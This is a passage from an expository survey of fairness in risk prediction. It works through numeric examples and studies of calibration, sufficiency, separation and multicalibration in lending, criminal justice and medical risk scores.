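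This fits Lippert-Rasmussen's tentative view that a lack of calibration in sentencing is unfair unless it reflects different base rates. He expresses a similar reservation in the article *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*. He does not conclude that judges should adjust risk scores by race, since preventing crime and preserving the courts' legitimacy also matter.

### A calibrated score that excludes creditworthy applicants

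Calibration does not guarantee fairness, even if fairness requires it. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to avoid lending to Black applicants. Within each postal district, Black and white applicants default at similar rates, but Black applicants mostly live in districts with higher rates. The bank scores people by district alone and ignores their income and credit history. Its scores are roughly calibrated for both groups, but the practice resembles redlining, the illegal refusal of loans to people in certain neighbourhoods.

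Suppose the bank has 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants, split between two districts. North has 900 white and 100 Black applicants, and South has the reverse. Based on credit history, each applicant is either safe, with a 5 percent risk of default, or risky, with a 30 percent risk. In North, 80 percent of each race are safe, so the default rate is 10 percent. In South, 40 percent of each race are safe, so the default rate is 20 percent. A repaid loan earns the bank $150 and a default costs it $850, so lending is profitable when the risk is below 15 percent.

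| | Score from credit history | Score from district |
|---|---|---|
| Possible scores | 0.05 or 0.30 | 0.10 or 0.20 |
| Calibrated by group? | yes | yes |
| Black applicants approved | 440 | 100 |
| White applicants approved | 760 | 900 |
| Safe Black applicants refused | 0 of 440 | 360 of 440 |
| Safe white applicants refused | 0 of 760 | 40 of 760 |
| Squared loss | 0.1125 | 0.1250 |
| Expected profit | $120,000 | $50,000 |

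The district score is perfectly calibrated, since 10 percent of applicants of each race with a score of 0.10 default, as do 20 percent of those with a score of 0.20. But the bank using it turns away 82 percent of the safe Black applicants and 5 percent of the safe white ones. The bank also gives up more than half its profit, so Corbett-Davies and Goel call this discrimination in the economist's sense of paying to avoid certain customers.

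If the bank can use race, it could exclude every Black applicant and still keep its scores calibrated, by giving all Black applicants their base rate, 0.19, as a score and scoring white applicants individually. The same method could favour white applicants. Their average risk is 11 percent, so giving all of them a score of 0.11 would get even the 240 risky ones approved.

### Why demanding accuracy blocks this

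All these schemes hide differences in risk by giving people the same score. As with any merging of calibrated scores, this raises squared loss by the variance of the merged risks. That variance is 0.010 in North and 0.015 in South, and their average, 0.0125, equals the difference between the two losses in the table. If the bank has to use the most accurate score its data allow, it must give every applicant a score of 0.05 or 0.30, which makes the scheme impossible.

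A looser accuracy requirement lets the bank wrongly refuse some safe applicants, but requiring calibration as well lowers the number it can refuse. Suppose a regulator lets the bank's average squared loss exceed the minimum by 0.001. Without a calibration requirement, the bank could raise a safe applicant's score from 0.05 to 0.15, which adds 0.01 to that person's expected loss. With 2,000 applicants, it could wrongly refuse up to 200 people. If the scores must also be calibrated, the bank has to merge safe applicants with enough risky ones to bring their average risk up to 15 percent. That adds at least 0.025 to the total loss for each safe person refused, so the bank could wrongly refuse no more than 80.

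Sufficiency could not adequately replace calibration in this test. If the bank raised every safe applicant's score to 0.15 and left the risky applicants at 0.30, the scores would still satisfy sufficiency, because applicants with the same score would have the same risk regardless of race. The bank could then refuse everybody if the accuracy requirement were loose enough. The raised scores would fail calibration by group, because they overstate the safe applicants' risk.

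The accuracy requirement also has a weakness, because it compares a score with the best one the available data allow. A bank that never collects credit histories would pass with its district score. Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore stress using all available data, and warn that designers who carelessly leave out important features can cause the same harm as malicious ones.

Requiring maximum accuracy would also forbid some schemes meant to help disadvantaged applicants. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) uses survey data to simulate a cautious lender. It constructs calibrated scores that give creditworthy people the same chance of a loan whether they have more or less education. Compared with the best prediction from all the data, these scores help creditworthy applicants with less education, hurt those with more, and increase the lender's losses.

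## Whether the predictor may use group membership

A developer who may use group membership loses no accuracy by requiring calibration, because the best possible score is then already calibrated by group. Many developers cannot use group membership because the law forbids it or nobody recorded it. For them, requiring calibration can make predictions less accurate, even if equal error rates are not required.

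### A score that gets worse by becoming calibrated

Take two groups of 400 people and a single yes-or-no feature, X:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| People with X = 1 | 100, of whom 80 have the outcome (80%) | 300, of whom 120 have the outcome (40%) |
| People with X = 0 | 300, of whom 60 have the outcome (20%) | 100, of whom 20 have the outcome (20%) |
| Everyone | 400, of whom 140 have the outcome (35%) | 400, of whom 140 have the outcome (35%) |

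People with a true risk of p who get the score p have an average squared loss of p(1 − p). The best score that uses group membership gives 0.8 to people in group 0 with X = 1, 0.4 to people in group 1 with X = 1, and 0.2 to everyone else. The 300 people with a score of 0.4 have an average loss of 0.24, and the other 500 have an average loss of 0.16. The overall average loss is therefore 0.19. The score is also calibrated by group.

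A predictor that uses only X must give everyone with X = 1 the same score. Half of these 400 people have the outcome, so the best score for them is 0.5, with a loss of 0.25. The best score for the others is still 0.2, with a loss of 0.16. The average loss is 0.205, which is 0.015 more than before because group membership carries information that X lacks. This score is calibrated overall but not by group, since a score of 0.5 corresponds to a risk of 80 percent in group 0 and 40 percent in group 1.

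Giving everyone 0.35 is calibrated by group, because both groups have that base rate. The loss is 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275.

| Score | Uses group membership? | Calibrated by group? | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.4 or 0.2 | yes | yes | 0.1900 |
| 0.5 or 0.2 | no | no | 0.2050 |
| 0.35 for everyone | no | yes | 0.2275 |

No other score based on X is calibrated by group. If a score separated people with X = 1 from the rest, its value for them would have to match both their 80 percent outcome rate in group 0 and their 40 percent rate in group 1. Assigning scores partly at random doesn't help. Suppose a share s of the people with X = 1 and a share t of the people with X = 0 get a particular score. The rate of the outcome among them is (80s + 60t)/(100s + 300t) in group 0 and (120s + 20t)/(300s + 100t) in group 1. These are equal only if s = 0 or s = t. So every score that someone with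 X = 1 can get must go to equal shares of people with X = 1 and X = 0. Together, these scores cover everyone with X = 1, so they also cover everyone with X = 0, and every score corresponds to a risk of 35 percent.

Calibration therefore raises squared loss by 0.0225 here, which is as much as knowing X could have reduced it. This increase does not come from requiring equal error rates. The base rates are equal, so the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues does not apply.

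At a threshold of 0.5, both scores that ignore the group lead to 65 percent correct decisions, but the constant score can do worse at other thresholds. If missing someone with the outcome is twice as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to flag anyone with a risk above one third. The score based on X then flags 400 people, with 200 false alarms and 80 missed cases, for an error total of 360 when each missed case counts twice. The constant score flags everyone, so it misses no one but has 520 false alarms, for a total of 520.

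The constant score doesn't seem to help anyone. Someone who knew the rates in the table and a person's group could recover the true risk from a score of 0.5 or 0.2, but no one could recover it from the constant score of 0.35.

### When no score is sufficient

Now suppose that X = 1 for half of each group, with the same risks as before, so the base rates are 50 percent in group 0 and 30 percent in group 1. A constant score no longer works, because the same score would correspond to a 50 percent risk in group 0 and a 30 percent risk in group 1. The usual base-rate score is unavailable because assigning it requires knowing the group.

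No score based on X is even sufficient. People with X = 1 must get some score, and their risk is higher in group 0. If any people with X = 0 get the same score, they dilute this difference without removing it, because they are equally common in both groups and have the same risk in both.

Diluting the score does not reduce the average gap either. The best score available from X, which is 0.6 or 0.2, has a gap of 0.2 for the half of the population with X = 1 and no gap for the other half, so its sufficiency gap is 0.1. The constant score of 0.4 has a gap of 0.1 for everyone. Every other score based on X also has a sufficiency gap of 0.1, so a developer might as well choose the most accurate one.

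### How Benger and Ligett measure the deviations

Benger and Ligett, in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), explain when this happens. They allow a predictor to use the features X in any way, including at random, but it learns about the group only through X. They then measure how far the score R is from sufficiency and separation:

Δsuff(R) = I(A; Y | R) and Δsep(R) = I(A; R | Y).

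Here I stands for mutual information, which is how much we learn about one variable by knowing another. Δsuff is the information that group membership gives about the outcome once the score is known, and Δsep is the information it gives about the score once the outcome is known. Δsuff is zero exactly when sufficiency holds, and Δsep is zero exactly when separation holds.

Mutual information belongs to a larger family of measures called f-information. They compare how often two values u and v occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

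I_f(U; V) = Σ P(u)P(v) · f( P(u,v) / (P(u)P(v)) ),

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = t log t gives mutual information, and f(t) = ½|t − 1| gives a measure based on total variation. For a yes-or-no outcome, the total-variation version of Δsuff is the sufficiency gap that Liu and colleagues use. With two groups, it is also twice a standard measure of multicalibration error.

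Because these measures are averages, small groups contribute little to them. Benger and Ligett acknowledge that this could be called unfair, but warn that worst-case measures can give rare examples too much weight.

The paper treats sufficiency as equivalent to calibration within groups, but its measures don't depend on the scores' numerical values. The results below therefore apply to calibration only after relabelling the scores. Results showing that sufficiency is impossible are the exception, because they also rule out calibration without any relabelling.

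### Why features can be too poor for sufficiency

The proof starts by calculating in two ways how much the score and the outcome together tell us about the group. We can count the score's information first and then what the outcome adds, or the other way round:

I(A; R) + Δsuff(R) = I(A; Y) + Δsep(R).

Rearranging gives

Δsuff(R) = Δsep(R) + I(A; Y) − I(A; R).

A score computed from X cannot tell us more about the group than X does, so I(A; R) is at most I(A; X). Hence

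Δsuff(R) ≥ Δsep(R) + I(A; Y) − I(A; X).

A sufficient score must reveal at least as much about group membership as the outcome does. If the features reveal less than that, no score computed from them can be sufficient. Removing all information about the group from the features therefore makes sufficiency impossible whenever the base rates differ.

In the second example, X carries no information about the group and the outcome carries about 0.030 bits, so no score can have a Δsuff below 0.030 bits. The constant score reaches this minimum, while the best score based on X has a Δsuff of 0.062 bits. The two scores have the same average gap, but mutual information is higher for one large gap than for several smaller gaps with the same total.

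The first example passes the test because, when base rates are equal, knowing the outcome doesn't help predict the group. But the sufficient score in that example is a constant, which is useless. So the theorem can rule out sufficiency in some cases, but passing its test doesn't mean that a sufficient score is worth having.

It also misses some impossible cases. Suppose the outcome occurs in 60 percent of group 0 and 40 percent of group 1, whatever the value of X, and that X correctly indicates the group of 90 percent of people in each. Then X carries 0.53 bits of information about the group, far more than the 0.03 bits that the outcome carries. But any score based on X gives each of its values to some people from both groups, whose risks are 60 and 40 percent, so no such score is sufficient. The best score has an average gap of only 0.036, although the gap is 0.18 for people whose X indicates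 the wrong group.

### The trade-off when the features reveal the group

Sufficiency is always possible if group membership adds no information about the outcome once the features are known. This is true when the features determine the group, for example when they include it. Benger and Ligett prove that, under this condition, the lowest possible Δsuff never rises as the permitted Δsep increases, and eventually reaches zero. The curve relating the two is also convex.

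To see why, suppose a coin toss decides which of two scores each person gets, and the result shows which one was used. Each deviation of the mixture is then the average of the two original ones. So any point on a straight line between two achievable combinations is also achievable, and the best combinations lie on that line or below it.

We can try this in the second example by letting the predictor see the group. Using total variation as the measure:

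| Score | Δsuff | Δsep | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.4 or 0.2, using group membership | 0 | 0.275 | 0.18 |
| A random half of people get a constant 0.4 in place of that score | 0.05 | 0.138 | 0.21 |
| 0.4 for everyone | 0.10 | 0 | 0.24 |

Convexity means that the first small relaxations of sufficiency improve separation the most. As Benger and Ligett conclude, relaxing the calibration requirement slightly can improve separation by a relatively large amount, but the theorem guarantees only a proportional improvement. In this example, accepting a tenth of the constant score's Δsuff is certain to reduce Δsep by at least a tenth, from 0.275 to 0.248 or less. Any further reduction depends on the data.

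Accuracy is the third part of the trade-off. Benger and Ligett measure performance by I(R; Y), the information the score gives about the outcome, and prove that requiring more separation, by permitting a smaller Δsep, never raises the highest possible performance. They leave the full three-way trade-off and efficient algorithms for finding the best scores to future research.

Their appendix also shows that an imperfect predictor can satisfy both separation and sufficiency when the outcome has more than two values. For example, suppose three coins each have a one-half chance of heads in group 0 and a one-quarter chance in group 1. The outcome is the exact sequence of heads and tails, and the predictor reports only the number of heads. The sequence determines this number in either group, so separation holds. Once the number is known, the possible sequences are equally likely in both groups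 (one-third each for two heads), so sufficiency also holds. If the outcome is yes-or-no, such as rearrest, and the base rates differ, only a perfect predictor can satisfy both conditions.

### Balancing the two in training

Gultchin, Giffard-Roisin and colleagues (2022) had already looked for good practical compromises in *Beyond Impossibility*. They object to Pleiss and colleagues' advice to choose one criterion, because a developer could pick whichever one a model happens to satisfy. Instead, they add a training penalty equal to max(Δsuff, Δsep), the larger of the deviations from sufficiency and separation. They measure each deviation on yes-or-no decisions rather than scores, and take the largest difference between groups rather than an average.

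They also prove that decisions can nearly satisfy both criteria only if they are nearly always right, nearly always wrong, or concern groups with nearly equal base rates. They present this as an approximate possibility result, since a very accurate classifier can have small gaps of both kinds. But this is little help in recidivism prediction, where about a third of decisions are wrong.

In the first of two case studies, they trained models with accuracy and the new penalty as separate objectives, and compared them with models that had an older penalty for unequal true-positive rates. On the COMPAS data, the gap in true-positive rates was about 0.2 without a fairness penalty, 0.098 with the older penalty and 0.09 with the new one. The new penalty also reduced the gap in false-positive rates from 0.054 to 0.037, but the gap in positive predictive values was slightly larger, at 0.12 compared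 with 0.11.

Results on the other datasets were mixed. The new penalty reduced the gap in positive predictive values from 0.27 to 0.21 on educational data and from 0.12 to 0.10 on the Adult income data, but a few of the 40 runs on each dataset had very high errors. On Adult, a penalty on separation alone gave better accuracy, and Gultchin et al. concede that it might be the better choice there. On the fourth dataset, which had handwritten digits coloured red or green, with colour as the group, the new penalty kept all four gaps between 0.033 and 0.04.

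In the second case study, they first trained models for accuracy alone and then fine-tuned them with the penalty. The idea came from Liu and colleagues' finding that ordinary training already tends to reduce the sufficiency gap. On the COMPAS data, fine-tuning reduced the larger of the two deviations by about 40 percent in training and validation, and accuracy stayed well above 60 percent. They left out the Adult data because of its high variance.

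These experiments show that one gap left by standard training can sometimes be reduced without greatly increasing another. They do not show that the resulting scores are calibrated, because applying a threshold discards most differences between scores.

### What happens to a representation later

Developers often divide prediction into stages. One model condenses the raw features into a representation, and other models make predictions from it without seeing the original data. Benger and Ligett draw three conclusions about the later stages, all assuming that no new information about the person enters:

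- Later processing cannot increase the deviation from separation.
- If the representation is sufficient, some later predictors are sufficient too, and the convex trade-off applies to them.
- If the representation reveals less about the group than the outcome does, no later predictor can be sufficient.

The last result is a reason to avoid removing too much information about the group. Each stage of processing can lose this information but cannot restore it, so repeated processing may make sufficiency impossible even if the original features allowed it.

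This matters for methods that build fairness into the representation itself. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, train representations to have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome. If the training succeeds completely, every decision based on the representation has equal error rates. But Δsep is then zero, and the earlier equation becomes

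I(A; R) = I(A; Y) − Δsuff(R).

A representation that satisfies exact separation contains less information about the group than the outcome does, unless it is also sufficient, and no later predictor can restore the missing information. For a yes-or-no outcome with different base rates across groups, the only exception is a representation that predicts the outcome perfectly. Enforcing exact separation at an early stage therefore rules out calibration for everyone who uses the representation afterwards.

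A later user who knows each person's group can get around this by assigning the true rate for each combination of representation and group. The theorem does not cover that case because the user has added new information.

### Weaker targets and proxies

If calibration is impossible without using group membership, a developer could try to minimize the worst violation instead, but according to *A Unifying Perspective on Multi-Calibration* (2023), this has strange results. When people with the same features have different risks depending on their group, the predictor that minimizes the worst violation spreads those people over many different scores so that the error at each score looks small. Finding such a predictor can also require an amount of data that grows with the number of possible feature combinations.

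The paper instead proposes a target that allows calibration errors about as large as the smallest error any predictor can achieve in a group's average score. The target also requires that people get the same score if their features imply the same chance of belonging to each group. An algorithm can reach this target with a manageable amount of data.

Meeting the target may still reduce accuracy a lot. In the first example above, a constant score of 0.35 gives both groups the right average, so the target allows almost no error and only scores close to that constant meet it. In the second, X carries no information about the group, so everyone must get the same score. The best constant has a squared loss of 0.24, compared with 0.20 for the best score based on X.

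Proxies can help if the features do say something about the group. Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, consider an auditor who has outcomes and features but no group labels. Someone else supplies a rule that guesses group membership from the features, along with the share e of people it gets wrong. If the score has a squared loss of L, its calibration error for the true group exceeds its error for the guessed group by at most

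min(e, √(L·e)).

With L = 0.2 and a rule that is wrong for 5 percent of people, the added term is at most 0.05, but this is again an average over the whole population, so the error in a small group can still be large. In the second example, no rule can do better than a coin toss, and the added term is 0.32 even though the actual calibration error of the best score is 0.05. Bharti and colleagues also show that correcting a score for the guessed groups lowers the largest error the score could have for the true groups.

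### How much group membership adds in practice

Group membership is unusually informative in the examples. In two studies of real data, leaving it out made predictions clearly miscalibrated but had little effect on the researchers' chosen measures of usefulness.

In *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) used health survey data on about 18,000 American adults. A model based on age and body mass index underestimated the risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for white patients. Among Asian patients with a predicted risk of 1 percent, about 2 percent had diabetes. Adding race and ethnicity to the model largely corrected these errors, but adding ten other features, including income and family history, did not.

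Yet the average benefit per person was worth only 1.5 percent of the cost of a screening test, or $1.50 if a test costs $100. For Asian patients it was about $7.70 at that price. Guidelines recommend screening people whose risk is above roughly 1.5 percent. 84 percent of Asian patients and 97 percent of Black patients got the same recommendation from both models. Most of the others were close to the threshold, where the benefits and costs of screening are nearly equal.

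This reassuring result depends on the threshold being set where people are indifferent between being screened and not. Coots and colleagues estimate that if a tight budget limited screening to the riskiest half of Americans, the benefit for racial minorities would be about ten times as large.

The audit in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* found a similar pattern. A model without race or gender underestimated Black borrowers' risk of default and overestimated women's. Adding both attributes corrected these errors but raised the AUC only from 0.665 to 0.667, with overlapping confidence intervals. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repays. It measures ranking, so it can miss errors in the level of the scores.

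Those errors affected the lender's annual return, which was 7.7 percent on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3 and 8.8 percent on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It was 8.3 percent on loans to men and 9.1 percent on loans to women. The researchers had to reconstruct the platform's secret risk score, but they also found that Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers paying the same interest rate.

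Both studies measured what happens when a predictor gains access to group membership. Neither imposed calibration on a predictor without that access, so they do not show how much this would reduce accuracy.

### Legal limits on using the group

According to the same audit, the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibit American lenders from intentionally basing lending decisions on race or gender, which lawyers call disparate treatment. These federal statutes would rule out the corrected model because it uses race, even though it is calibrated.

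Courts have also read these statutes to prohibit disparate impact, in which a neutral practice harms a protected group without adequate justification. In *A.B. & S. Auto Service v. South Shore Bank* (1997), a federal court in Illinois required the lender to show that its practice had "a manifest relationship to the creditworthiness of the applicant".

Using gender to correct the risk scores would be disparate treatment, but leaving it out could lead a lender to charge women too much for their actual risk. As of December 2025, *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* reported that nobody had litigated these issues for algorithmic pricing. Finding new features that explain the difference in risk would avoid the dilemma, but the researchers do not know what those features would be.

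### Zhao et al.'s open question

Zhao and colleagues ended their paper by saying that, in theory, it was "still not clear whether calibration will harm utility", or how useful a calibrated predictor could be at best. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* had partly answered this two years earlier. It argued that, for groups the features can identify, multicalibration has "virtually no cost", because a correction procedure can make a predictor multicalibrated while keeping its error about the same or reducing it.

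Zhao et al. assumed that developers know people's groups during training but not when making predictions. In that setting, calibration can reduce accuracy, as the rise in squared loss from 0.205 to 0.2275 shows. Benger and Ligett's theorem shows that it can also be impossible. But if group membership adds no information about the outcome once the features are known, calibration does not reduce accuracy, even though the predictor has no direct access to group membership.

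The limit is only partly known. If the base rates are equal, giving everyone the base rate μ is always an option, so the best calibrated score without group membership has a loss of at least that of the best score based on X and at most μ(1 − μ). The first example reaches this upper bound, so the bound can't be lowered without further assumptions about the data.

Approximate calibration raises the loss less than exact calibration does. The score of 0.5 or 0.2 in that example has a sufficiency gap of 0.075. Giving a random half of people 0.35 instead would halve the gap and raise the squared loss to about 0.216, though another method might reach the same gap with a lower loss. No simple formula yet gives the lowest possible loss for a chosen gap, although Benger and Ligett have since solved a related problem for yes-or-no decisions based on calibrated scores.

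## Small groups and limited data

A developer who is allowed to use group membership still has to estimate each group's true rates from past cases. For a small group, these estimates can be further from the truth than the scores they replace. Calibration can then make predictions worse, even though it would not reduce accuracy with unlimited data.

### When a correction does more harm than good

Suppose a fraction p of the people in a group with a certain score have the outcome, but the developer sees only the rate in a sample of n people. The typical distance between the sample rate and p, called the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n). Using the sample rate as the new score instead of p adds the square of this distance, p(1 − p)/n, to the expected squared loss.

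If the original score was 0.25, it was too low by 0.05, and fixing that removes 0.05² = 0.0025 from the loss. Whether the correction is worthwhile depends on the size of the sample:

| | 50 people | 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the rate | 0.065 | 0.0065 |
| Loss removed by the correction | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Loss added by noise | 0.0042 | 0.00004 |
| Net change in squared loss | +0.0017 | −0.0025 |

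In this example, the correction helps, on average, only when there are more than 84 people in the same group with about the same score.

Few people share the same score, so developers usually group scores into bins and estimate one rate for each bin. If everyone in a bin then gets the same score, the scores no longer reflect real differences between them. Wider bins lose more of these differences, but narrower bins give noisier rates because they contain fewer people.

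A developer who doesn't know that a score already equals each person's true risk may recalibrate it and make it less accurate, especially in a small group. If the group's true risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, squared loss rises least when the number of intervals is about the cube root of the number of people, which is 4 for 50 people and 17 for 5,000. Even then, it rises from 0.167 by about 0.019 with 50 people and by about 0.0009 with 5,000. Jin and colleagues avoid intervals by fitting small decision trees, but fitting trees also requires data from enough people.

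A third drawback is that cases set aside to estimate corrections cannot be used to train the model. This matters more when there are more corrections to estimate, and multicalibration can require very many.

### The multicalibration algorithm

The algorithm in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* takes a list of groups, which may overlap, and an allowed error α. It also takes an interval width w and the share γ of the population that the smallest group makes up. It then works as follows:

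1. Give everyone a score of 0.5, or start from an existing model's scores.
2. Pick a group and an interval, and find the group's members whose current scores are in that interval. Skip them if they make up less than a share αw of the group.
3. Compare their average score with an estimate of how often they have the outcome.
4. If the two differ by more than α, add the difference to each of these people's scores. Set any score that falls below 0 to 0, and any that rises above 1 to 1.
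5. Repeat for every group and interval until a full pass produces no corrections.
6. Give everyone in the same interval the average score of that interval.

(In step 4 the algorithm may also correct differences between α/2 and α, because its estimates are not exact.)

Correcting one group's scores can make another group's scores less calibrated. For example, raising some women's scores also raises those of the older women among them, which may have been calibrated before. But the algorithm can't return to earlier scores, because every correction lowers the squared loss on the true distribution.

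To see why, let ν be the true rate among the people in step 3 minus their average score, and let δ be the amount that the algorithm adds. Their average squared loss falls by

2δν − δ² = ν² − (δ − ν)².

If the estimate is exact, δ equals ν and the loss falls by ν². Otherwise the fall is smaller by the square of the estimation error. Suppose the average score is 0.30 and the true rate is 0.40. An exact correction lowers the loss by 0.01, and an estimate of 0.45 lowers it by 0.0075. But an estimate of 0.52 is further from the true rate than the original average score, and raises the loss by 0.0044. Cutting scores off at 0 and 1 cannot raise the loss, since no true probability lies outside that range.

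The proof assumes that estimates are accurate to within α/4 and that the algorithm corrects only differences of at least α/2. Each correction lowers the squared loss by at least 3α²/16 for the people whose predictions it changes. (The published proof guarantees only a third of this because of an algebra error.) Predictions start at 0.5, so the squared loss can fall by at most 0.25 in total, and the algorithm stops after at most 4/(3α³wγ) corrections.

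Step 6 is different because it merges scores, which can raise the loss. Hébert-Johnson and her co-authors prove that if the algorithm starts from an existing model, the final squared loss exceeds that model's by less than 6α. This guarantee is loose, since α = 0.01 allows an increase of almost 0.06, which is large for a model with a loss of 0.15. They also show that if the corrections change the scores a lot, the loss must have fallen. Błasiok and colleagues describe the drawback as a more complex model.

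*Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) points out that the original pseudocode does not produce a list of corrections to apply to new people. The paper's implementation, which uses ten intervals and α = 0.01, records every correction and replays them in order for each new person.

### How much data the guarantee needs

For the corrections to hold up on new people, the number of cases needed is at most proportional to

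log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 · γ^1.5).

Going from 20 groups to 400 only doubles this sample size, but halving the allowed error multiplies it by 45, and making the smallest group ten times smaller multiplies it by 32. If scores only had to be right on average in each group, the last two factors would be 4 and 10.

The difference arises because each correction moves people into new intervals. Chance patterns in the sample therefore influence which sets of people the algorithm checks next, and it can overfit. Hébert-Johnson et al. limit this by adding random noise to the comparisons, a technique borrowed from data privacy.

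Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, show that the mild dependence on the number of groups is quite general. They study when one predictor can do almost as well for every group as the best predictor for that group in a benchmark class. This is always possible for squared loss and calibration error, and the data needed grow only with the logarithm of the number of groups. It can be impossible for a weighted sum of false-positive and false-negative rates, the kind of measure that Pleiss and colleagues tried to equalize.

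Accurate prediction remains hardest for small groups. According to Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk*, the excess share of wrong decisions in a group with N training cases generally falls like 1/√N. It falls like 1/N if each group has some rule in the benchmark class that is always right for that group. Going from 50 to 5,000 cases would cut the excess by a factor of about 10 at the general rate and about 100 at the faster one. The faster rate doesn't apply to loan defaults and rearrests, which are too unpredictable for any rule to be always right.

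### Measured effects on accuracy

In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) tested multicalibration algorithms in more than 45,000 runs. They used nine datasets. Five were tables about people, covering income, bank marketing, credit default, mortgages (HMDA) and medical care (MEPS), while two contained text and two contained images. Each dataset had between 10 and 20 overlapping groups, such as "Black women" or "married, over 60", and every group made up at least 0.5 percent of the data.

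The models ranged from logistic regression and decision trees to large neural networks for text and images. For each one, Hansen and colleagues compared ordinary training with several ways of correcting the scores afterwards. These were the algorithm described above, a newer family of multicalibration algorithms, and older methods that ignore groups, such as isotonic regression. Isotonic regression finds the best adjustment of the scores that never reverses the order of any two. Correcting a model usually meant holding back some of its training data for the correction, whereas the uncorrected models could train on all of it.

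The table shows a smoothed measure of calibration error in the worst group, followed by the share of correct decisions:

| Dataset and model | No correction | Multicalibration algorithm | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, DistilBERT | 0.060; 91.5% | 0.043; 91.5% | 0.032; 91.6% |
| Amazon reviews, ResNet-56 | 0.094; 86.7% | 0.047; 84.8% | 0.078; 86.3% |
| Medical care, small neural network | 0.086; 86.4% | 0.104; 83.5% | 0.089; 86.4% |
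| Medical care, naive Bayes | 0.287; 71.4% | 0.104; 83.5% | 0.122; 83.1% |

On toxic comments, calibration improved without reducing accuracy, and isotonic regression did better than the multicalibration algorithm, which is designed for groups. On Amazon reviews, the multicalibration algorithm halved the worst group's error but lowered accuracy by two percentage points. On medical care data, it made a well-calibrated neural network worse on both measures but greatly improved naive Bayes, a simple model known for overconfident scores.

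After correction, the medical care figures are exactly the same for all six types of model, down to the standard deviations. This is probably because the setting that did best on validation data gave the whole training set to the correction step, leaving nothing for the original model. If so, the drop from 86.4 to 83.5 percent comes from replacing the neural network altogether, and doesn't measure the effect of correcting it.

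The mortgage data show more clearly how holding data out can reduce accuracy. For a small neural network, the worst group's calibration error was lowest when 40 percent of the training data went to the correction step, but accuracy was highest when only 10 percent did. Using 40 percent instead of 10 lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. Hansen and colleagues found similar trade-offs for decision trees and logistic regression on most of the tabular datasets, mainly when they held out between 40 and 80 percent of the data.

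Using the same data twice would avoid this choice, but it is risky. On the credit default data, reuse raised the worst group's calibration error by 0.05 to 0.1 for many models. A neural network may already look calibrated on its own training data, which leaves nothing for the algorithm to correct.

Multicalibration brought no statistically significant improvement for small neural networks on most of the tabular data, with the mortgage data the main exception. It helped in five of six experiments on text and images, where data were more plentiful. In the best case, a model for detecting cancer in tissue images, the worst group's error fell from about 0.07 to 0.02 with almost no loss of accuracy. Finding good settings was laborious, and Hansen and colleagues recommend trying isotonic regression first because it has no settings to tune.

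Some of the remaining error may be sampling noise. The medical care dataset has about 10,000 people, so a group with 0.5 percent of them has about 50 members, and fewer in the test set. Even a perfectly calibrated score would appear miscalibrated for a group that small, and taking the worst of 10 to 20 such groups would select the one with the largest chance error. The share of correct decisions is also a crude measure of the corrections' effect, because the theory predicts a fall in squared loss, which could happen without changing any decisions at a threshold of 0.5.

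### Recalibration in medicine

Medical researchers often correct risk scores for particular populations, usually with simpler methods. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Risk Stratification in Chronic Kidney Disease Progression* compares one model for all patients with separate models for Black and white patients. Among Black patients to whom the shared model gave a five-year risk of about 28 percent, almost 36 percent had the outcome. Among those to whom the separate model gave a risk of about 30 percent, about 33 percent did. Calibration error at these scores therefore added about 0.006 to squared loss with the shared model and 0.001 with the separate one.

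A common compromise for small samples is to estimate only an intercept, which moves all scores up or down, and a slope, which spreads them out or pulls them together. *Evaluation of Diabetes Risk Models Applied to the Prediction of Incident Dysglycaemia* does this separately for three cohorts: African migrants, residents of Soweto and people in northern Sweden. The average gap between predicted and actual risk fell, reaching 0.5 to 2.3 percentage points for the models with reported figures. If the slope is positive, this correction keeps everyone in a cohort in the same order, so it preserves the distinctions between them.

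Some groups can be too small even for a separate intercept and slope. *Testing the Transportability of the Psychosis Metabolic Risk Calculator in Canada (Quebec)* had data on 447 white patients and 54 Black patients, but only 11 to 18 patients in each of the other four categories. With 11 people and a true rate of 30 percent, the standard error of the observed rate is 14 percentage points. The researchers re-estimated the effect of ethnicity in the model and fitted one intercept and slope for the whole sample. Calibration improved, and the model's ranking of patients improved slightly.

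Applying the same correction to everyone's scores does not necessarily reduce differences between groups. *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults* reports that Platt scaling, which fits a single S-shaped curve to the scores, improved overall calibration but widened these differences. However, the study expresses the differences as ratios, which can get worse even when both groups' errors fall. If two groups' errors fall from 0.10 and 0.08 to 0.02 and 0.01, the ratio moves from 0.8 to 0.5, further from the ideal of 1.

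Corrections may also work less well in a new population. In *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction in multi-ethnic Asian populations*, recalibrating an American risk score improved its calibration across sexes and ethnic groups in one Singapore cohort. The recalibrated score also performed better than the original in a second cohort, but its risk estimates were still inaccurate for Chinese men, Chinese women and Malay women.

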